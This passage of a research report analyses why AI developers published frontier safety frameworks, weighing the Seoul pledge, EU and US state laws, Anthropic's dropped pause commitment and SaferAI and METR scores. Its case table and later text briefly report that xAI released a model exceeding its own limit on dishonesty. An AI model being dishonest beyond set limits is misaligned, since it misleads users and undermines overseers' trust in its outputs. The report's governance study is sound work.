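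The five influences are also not independent of each other. Most of the North American companies are also closer to the frontier, more exposed to American critics and nearer to METR's offices in California than the rest. Separating the influences would require several pairs of companies that differ in one respect and match in the others. The twenty companies include only two reasonable pairs, Naver with Samsung and G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute, which is too few.

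## When publication became a legal duty, 2025 to 2026

The Seoul pledge carried no penalty for companies that broke it. Europe and California have since adopted laws with penalties, so if pressure made developers publish, the laws should have had more effect than the pledge. The laws clearly changed what several developers wrote, because Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI all produced documents tied to the new rules. But the laws have not visibly led any new developers to publish, and some of these documents list more dangers while committing the company to less.

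### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

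The Act gives few details, so the EU supplied them in its Code of Practice, the voluntary rules that Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to manage four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for staff at AI companies.

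For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported. On 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, an early stage of enforcement well short of a fine.

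California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. California does not seem to have fined anyone under the law yet.

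New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require more detailed frameworks than California does, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a similar law. CSIS found that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation, which California and New York do not.

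The EU's penalty is much larger than California's. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, California's $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's 3% of turnover is $600 million, or about 11 days. A developer that cared only about fines would therefore worry far more about the EU's rules.

### Who published near the legal dates

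Four companies have published or revised frameworks that cite the new rules:

| Document | Date | Rules cited | Distance from the nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | California's law | 13 days before it took effect |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | 30 December 2025 | California's law | 2 days before it took effect |
| Microsoft, second Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | EU Code, California's and New York's laws | One to two months after California's law took effect |
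| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | EU Code, California's law | 66 days before EU enforcement began |
| xAI, rewritten framework | 30 June 2026 | EU Code | 33 days before EU enforcement began |

Two of the five documents came out in the 31 days before a legal date. There were two such periods between August 2025 and August 2026, covering 17% of the year, so if publication dates were spread evenly, at least two of five documents would fall in them about 20% of the time. Extending each period to 33 days adds xAI's June version, and the chance of at least three documents falling in them is about 4%. The result is unreliable because two extra days change it so much, and either figure is much weaker evidence of clustering than the rush before Paris.

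Developers may still have been under at least as much pressure from the law as from the pledge. The Paris summit gave companies an audience on a particular day, with critics ready to count who had published, whereas the legal duty began on 1 January, a public holiday. Developers that already had a framework could also argue that it met most of the new requirements while they worked on a better one. OpenAI may have relied on another document from January, so its May date is not evidence that it was late. Some of the February 2025 clustering may therefore reflect the summit's publicity, since a legal deadline usually attracts little.

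The dates of other developers' revisions are harder to interpret. NVIDIA's August 2025 version coincided with the start of the EU duties, but Google DeepMind's September 2025 and April 2026 versions were not as close to any legal date. Meta released its April 2026 revision with a new model, which explains the timing at least as well as the start of EU enforcement four months later. Amazon was still testing models in January 2026 under the framework it had published for the Paris summit.

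Mistral is the hardest case to explain by legal pressure. It said in July 2025 that it would sign the EU Code, but it still had not published a framework in June 2026, possibly because European law mainly requires developers to manage risks and answer to the regulator. OpenAI, for instance, describes its public document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. A company could therefore meet much of what European rules require without publishing anything that METR would count.

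The laws were also unlikely to create many new adopters. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above California's compute threshold as of May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft also wrote documents with the law in mind, so either the estimates missed some models or the companies were preparing for larger ones. All four companies already had frameworks and were doing roughly what the law requires, so their compliance doesn't show whether pressure would have moved other companies to publish.

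### More dangers, few new limits

Microsoft provided the clearest evidence of what caused a revision. In a change log at the end of its second framework, it presented the update as following the EU Code and the California and New York laws, and listed changes made to match them. Comparably direct evidence is missing for most of the February 2025 frameworks. New York's law was still almost a year from taking effect, so Microsoft was also acting ahead of a legal deadline.

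Microsoft's initial check, once limited to models built for frontier capabilities or trained with more than 10^26 operations, now applies to any model that the new laws cover. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so Microsoft may have to check models it could previously have skipped. It also checks other developers' models that it has substantially retrained.

Other changes are mostly nominal. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked dangers, which had covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. For the three older dangers, it describes what a model can do at low, medium, high and critical risk levels. For the two new ones, it says only that it is researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept, so there is no threshold for a model to cross.

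OpenAI (2026) instead published a second framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It described the second framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of the new laws. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to this framework and decides which ones are needed.

The OpenAI document is more detailed than that description suggests, with three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the top cyber tier, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than testing beforehand.

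Harmful manipulation is a useful marker of European influence because the EU Code requires signatories to address it and California's law does not. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all list it in their 2026 documents, using the Code's name for it, and none defines a working threshold. The subject was not new to OpenAI, which had worried about AI persuasion since 2023. Still, three companies with different histories adopted the same category at about the same stage of development, as one would expect if they were all working from the same legal text.

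In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR". It had not credited METR in this way when it announced its first framework in 2023. So both an idea from the safety community and a demand from regulators shaped the document, but only the demand explains why OpenAI wrote it in 2026.

### Anthropic's two documents

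Anthropic had the closest ties to the safety community of any developer. It endorsed California's bill in September 2025, arguing that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and several rivals already followed (Anthropic, 2025). In December, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

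Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than adapting its Responsible Scaling Policy for the purpose. It kept the scaling policy as a voluntary document, which it said would reflect best practice even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

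A more sympathetic explanation is that, under California's law, a company can face a fine for breaking any promise in its framework, including an ambitious one that it made in good faith and then could not keep. A careful lawyer would advise even a company that believed in frameworks to promise only what it was sure it could do, and to state its hopes outside the framework. The law therefore discourages the detailed commitments that made the voluntary frameworks worth having.

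Whichever explanation is right, a thin document is poor evidence that a company was unconvinced. Anthropic had published a framework before any government asked for one, and it still wrote a modest text once a fine was possible. If convinced and unconvinced companies both write cautiously for regulators, caution is of little use in telling them apart. This is less of a problem for the frameworks written for Paris, because nobody could fine a company for breaking a promise in them.

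The compliance framework is also broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, its coverage of cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy two months later, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Because of the law, at least one Anthropic framework still covered those subjects.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it praised California's law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. Sixty-seven days later, it openly dropped its own best-known commitment. The law did not prevent this, because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

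### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version contains a small set of commitments that Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do, and a separate, more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against model theft by the most capable governments from its commitments to the industry recommendations. It kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals that it said were not hard commitments.

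Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the revision in February 2025, about seven months before California adopted its law. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the revision to the law just because it came 54 days after the law took effect. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and in 2023 he had worked with METR to develop and promote the original idea.

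Holden Karnofsky's arrival is the best-documented case of someone from the safety community joining a developer and changing its framework, and the change loosened the company's commitments. Tests for persuasion often rely on the assumption that a hire from this community will lead to a stricter framework, but safety researchers disagree about what a good framework contains, and a persuasive researcher can argue for looser commitments.

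Karnofsky gave several reasons. The policy's next levels seemed to require security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing, or nearly pausing, possibly for years. He also thought it would do little good if Anthropic paused alone, because some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and the evidence of danger would probably be too unclear to persuade governments to act.

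He thought the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment as well. Staff knew that declaring a model had crossed the next danger threshold could badly damage the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, though. He also denied that the revision was a response to greater danger from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation.

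Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition. Gallagher quotes him as telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The two explanations are compatible, since a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. But Karnofsky presented the revision mainly as a way to fix a badly designed policy, while Kaplan made it sound more like a concession.

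Many critics saw a broken promise, and Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this view was common among outsiders who follow the company closely. A commenter on Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The policy had always contained an escape clause, but at first it covered only an extreme emergency. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to cover cases where rivals were about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

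Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep.

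Karnofsky's account also makes it hard to separate persuasion from pressure. He and METR had expected frameworks to work partly through embarrassment, because a company would try hard to meet a standard it had publicly set itself. He credits this with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, since staff in many departments knew that the company had committed itself. People who already believed in safety were using a public promise to put pressure on their colleagues. He thinks outside pressure can also lead a company to hire people who care about safety even when its leaders don't. A new safety team would then be a result of pressure, even if it later persuaded the company of something.

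### Laws built from the companies' own frameworks

The laws came partly from the voluntary frameworks. Karnofsky writes that one of the frameworks' original aims was to try out practices that governments could later require, and Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

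After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to propose another approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They recommended "trust but verify", under which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener drew on that advice when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). By then, five months after the Paris summit, twelve developers already had frameworks.

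Microsoft's framework helped, in a small way, to justify a legal requirement to publish one. Microsoft published it in February 2025 because it had promised to. In September, Anthropic named Microsoft among the companies whose existing practice showed that California's bill was reasonable. The bill became law, and in February 2026 Microsoft revised its framework to match.

This weakens the comparison between the pledge and the laws. A fair test would increase the pressure on companies and change nothing else, but lawmakers set the requirements partly according to what companies were already willing to do. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. California's lawmakers, for example, added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it. Complying was therefore easy for most of the companies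 covered, so a small response to these laws is weak evidence of how they would respond to more demanding ones.

CSIS argues that laws and company practice developed together, with many of the same people involved in both. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU Code. The compute threshold in most of the American bills came from a 2023 order by President Biden. Some companies have also asked for more legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system that would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company that lobbies for a duty is not simply being coerced when it complies, although it may want a mild national law partly to avoid stricter ones.

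Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause. California may now try to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and order emergency shutdowns. If California adopts these proposals, developers will have to meet standards they did not write, and their response will be a much better test of legal pressure than SB 53 has been.

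## Did frameworks written to the deadline differ from earlier ones?

A company that publishes a framework only to be seen publishing one has little reason to make it demanding, so the content of the frameworks is another test of why late adopters wrote them. The three developers that published before the Seoul pledge have better frameworks, on average, than the nine that published later. But the companies that published around the Paris deadline scored higher than the two that published months before it, so closeness to the deadline doesn't explain the gap.

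### Late adopters in other fields

The idea that late adopters have different motives draws heavily on a 1983 study of American cities by the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities adopted civil service rules, which based hiring on merit rather than political loyalty. Before about 1915, a city's own characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the rules, which suggests that officials were trying to solve local problems. After that, these characteristics no longer helped to predict adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that late adopters introduced the rules because people had come to see them as something a proper city should have.

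If AI developers behave as the cities did, the first few wrote frameworks to deal with dangers they expected from their own models, and the rest wrote them because serious developers were supposed to have them. Late adopters that were complying for show should then have written weaker frameworks. This prediction goes beyond the original finding, which covered when cities adopted the rules but not how well they applied them.

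The lack of a link between adoption and local needs also doesn't prove that nobody inside wanted the change. *Civil Service Adoption in America*, a later study, points to the political influence of city employees, which earlier researchers had largely overlooked, and gives examples of employee groups that brought about reform. Staff at Amazon or Microsoft may likewise have argued for a framework without outsiders knowing.

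Late adopters may also write documents that are complete but generic. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied how more than 2,700 hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for improving an organisation's work. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs, while later ones tended to adopt the standard version. A generic safety framework could likewise include every expected heading, so a checklist of headings would not detect the problem.

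### Scores by publication date

The most detailed ratings come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

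The last column below adds up METR's December 2025 findings on which of its nine common elements each framework contains.

| Developer | First framework | Stelling score | METR elements, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | 9 |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | 5 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | 9 |
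| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 | 16% | 6 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 4 |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | 16% | 5 |

The three developers that published before the Seoul pledge average 29.0%, and the nine late adopters average 15.8%, a difference of 13.2 percentage points. Only 3 of the 220 possible groups of three developers average at least 29.0%, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

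The gap mostly disappears if the dividing line is the start of 2025. The five developers that published before then average 21.6%, against 17.3% for the seven that published in February or March. If the twelve were split at random into groups of five and seven, the group of five would lead by at least this much about one time in five. Naver and Magic, which published more than seven months before the deadline, average only 10.5%.

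METR's counts show much the same pattern, with averages of 9.0 elements for the first three developers, 6.0 for Naver and Magic, and 7.1 for the seven that published in 2025. But METR drew up its list from the first three developers' frameworks, so they were bound to score well. The comparison between the other two groups is fairer, and there the companies that published around the deadline scored higher.

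The two measures together give some support to the hospital pattern. Of the six frameworks that contain all nine elements, the three from before Seoul average 29% on Stelling's scale, while those from G42, Meta and Microsoft average 21%. Security for model weights shows how frameworks with the same elements can score differently. METR counts this element as present in the frameworks of Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon's description of its security measures 74%, Meta's 10% and xAI's 0%. xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

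### Scores for later versions

These comparisons are imperfect because Stelling and colleagues scored the versions current in 2025, not the first editions. Anthropic had been revising its framework for 20 months by the time it published the version they assessed, while Amazon's was a first attempt. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect experience with writing frameworks.

Revision doesn't always raise a score, though. Google DeepMind published its second version six days before the Paris summit. It replaced that with a vaguer third version in September 2025, when no summit was approaching, and lost marks in several areas. The second version had illustrated its threshold for AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the third referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance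 function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk it was adding compared with its competitors.

OpenAI's first framework also included a programme for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues did not find it in the second. The gap might therefore be larger or smaller if the first editions were scored.

### Missing risk officers and auditors

Almost none of the frameworks provide for the independent oversight that is normal in banking or nuclear power. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit.

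The weakness in internal audit has little to do with publication dates. The three developers that published before Seoul average 11.7%, and the seven that published around the deadline average 12.1%. Microsoft, which published two days before the Paris summit, had the highest score, 50%. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for what a company wrote in its framework, so some companies may have auditors who check this work but received no credit for them.

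The lack of an internal auditor is therefore poor evidence that a company wrote its framework for show. OpenAI published its framework 14 months before the deadline, yet scored zero for both the risk officer and internal audit. It did well on other forms of oversight, such as a board safety committee.

### G42, Microsoft and Naver

G42 has the third-highest score of the twelve, although it published four days before the summit. Its strongest area was governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. But SaferAI, which did the scoring, is G42's adviser. The researchers did publish their reasons for every score so that others could check them. Without G42, the average score for the companies that published around the deadline falls from 17.3% to 16.2%, so its inclusion hardly affects the comparison.

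Microsoft scored 18% overall, but its results varied widely. It scored 7% for identifying risks, the joint lowest, and 28% for treating them, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. It also did better than any other developer at naming who was responsible for managing risk. One plausible reason is that a large company with long experience of compliance could reuse its existing procedures, while analyzing dangers specific to advanced AI was newer work that it had less reason to do thoroughly before the deadline.

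Naver, by contrast, published early, but its framework was weak. It scored 90% for its testing schedule and 90% for giving its board the final decision, but 0% for security measures. It also set no capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. The foreign customers Naver hoped to win may have cared more about who was in charge than about these thresholds.

### Promises with no publication date

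The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 show what companies do with a promise that has no deadline. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that signed. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

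The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies did best where they had other reasons to act. For example, all 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

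Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, three of those eleven, had all published frameworks by March 2025, and METR finds some commitment on securing model weights in each. The Seoul pledge therefore seems to have led companies to write publicly about a subject they had neglected under the earlier promise. Meta's score of 10% for its description of security measures suggests that it still wrote as little as it could.

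The White House study is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting the gap between early and late frameworks. The seven companies that signed first scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them, and neither had a deadline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Similarly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks may be stronger because those companies had more safety staff, whatever Amazon's or Microsoft's motives.

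Eight companies appear in both studies and rank in nearly the same order. The rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. NVIDIA ranks seventh and Cohere eighth in both. The studies aren't fully independent, because Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks as evidence, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had them. Still, a company's general record on safety promises seems to predict the quality of its framework better than the publication date does.

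That record is less useful for predicting whether a company would publish at all. IBM scored 53% on its White House commitments, ahead of NVIDIA and Cohere, but never published a framework that METR counts.

### The twelve cases side by side

| Developer | Days before the Paris summit | Stated motive | Contact with the safety community before publication | Thresholds | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
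| Anthropic | 510 | Risk is growing fast and is hard to measure | ARC Evals originated the approach | Yes | Revised often; dropped its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | 420 | Presented with its work for the Bletchley summit | Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 | Yes | Revised in 2025; second framework added for new laws |
| Google DeepMind | 269 | Following an emerging approach | Had its own safety researchers | Yes | Applied to Gemini 2.0; revised three times |
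| Naver | 238 | Selling "sovereign AI" | None named | No | Replaced in 2026 |
| Magic | 223 | Not known | Not known | Yes | Not known |
| Meta | 7 | "In line with" the Seoul pledge | None named | Yes | Applied to a model that crossed a threshold |
| G42 | 4 | Keeping the Seoul pledge | METR and SaferAI helped to write it | Yes | Not known |
| Microsoft | 2 | "Has its genesis" in the Seoul pledge | None named | Yes | Revised to match new laws |
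| Amazon | 1 (probable) | "Consistent with" the Seoul pledge | METR gave feedback | Yes | Used to test Nova Premier and a later model |
| xAI | 0 | None given | Dan Hendrycks had advised it since 2023 | Mostly placeholders | Missed its own date; exceeded its own limit on dishonesty |
| Cohere | Not fixed; announced 1 day after the summit opened | Several commitments, including the Seoul pledge | None named | No | Not known |
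| NVIDIA | Not fixed | Not known | Not known | No | New version for August 2025 |

Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the last week before the deadline, linked their frameworks to the pledge and set thresholds. Their acknowledged contact with the safety community, however, ranged from none to joint writing. If contact had been the main reason for publishing, the companies without it would probably have published later or not at all.

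Companies that had contact didn't clearly write better documents either. Amazon, G42 and xAI, the three with known contact, average 19.3%, or 17.0% without G42. The other four companies that published around the deadline average 15.8%.

The companies differed most in what they did after publishing. Meta named no outside adviser but later applied its thresholds to a model that crossed one of them. xAI had the longest-standing adviser of any late adopter and the worst record of following its own framework. Among these companies, early contact with an adviser was a poor predictor of how well a company later followed its framework, perhaps because an adviser can improve the text without having any say over a product launch.

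Companies' own accounts of their conduct are little help. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described both Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' survey answers. By then xAI had released a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

Early and late adopters were also criticised for similar faults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

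### Other reasons for a weak framework

Less capable models are probably the most important alternative explanation for the low scores. A company far from the frontier has fewer dangers to plan for and usually fewer people to do the planning. Stelling and colleagues identify five developers as leading in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Separating these from the rest changes the comparison:

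| Average score | First published before 2025 | First published in February or March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers | 29.0% | 18.5% |
| Other seven | 10.5% | 16.8% |

Among the leaders, companies that published around the deadline did worse, as the theory of symbolic adoption predicts. Among the others, they did better. The groups are tiny, with only two companies in each of two cells, but if deadlines generally produced weak frameworks, companies that published around the deadline should have done worse in both groups.

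A developer's low capability could also make its framework look stronger. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's promise of annual outside audits, for example, is less demanding if the company has no frontier model to audit.

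Haste is harder to distinguish from a lack of conviction, because both produce vague documents. The late adopters had almost nine months, but a company with a small safety team may have spent most of that time on other work. A company that was only rushed should improve its framework after the deadline. Meta did, but only after 14 months. xAI's next version was more complete than its draft but weaker in places.

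The raters may also favour documents in the style of their own community. A company that followed METR's example drafts or advice would include the elements that METR looks for. Cohere, which rejected capability thresholds on principle, came last on both measures partly because it lacked thresholds and the commitments that depend on them.

This bias probably isn't the full explanation. SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in older industries, and it gave some of its best marks to companies outside the usual group. NVIDIA scored highest for building attention to risk into daily work, and Cohere scored highest for prioritizing the most likely and severe harms.

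Other raters would order the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, also considers what companies do, including their safety research, and it gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. On these figures, Meta's framework was about as good as Google DeepMind's, but Meta did much less to support it. That is better evidence of symbolic adoption than a weak document would be, although the result depends partly on what Stein-Perlman chose to count.

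The scores themselves hardly change the odds that a company acted under pressure. Three of the seven companies that published around the deadline scored below the median of 18%, compared with two of the five that published earlier, or 43% against 40%. Suppose these are the chances that a company under pressure and a convinced company, respectively, will write a below-median framework. Under the illustrative odds used earlier, the probability that a company which published in the final eight days was under pressure then rises from 56% to

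(0.9 × 0.43) / (0.9 × 0.43 + 0.7 × 0.40) = 58%

The calculation oversimplifies by treating all seven companies as pressured and all five earlier ones as convinced. If some of the seven were convinced, the true difference between the two kinds of company could be larger, but twelve frameworks are too few to measure it.
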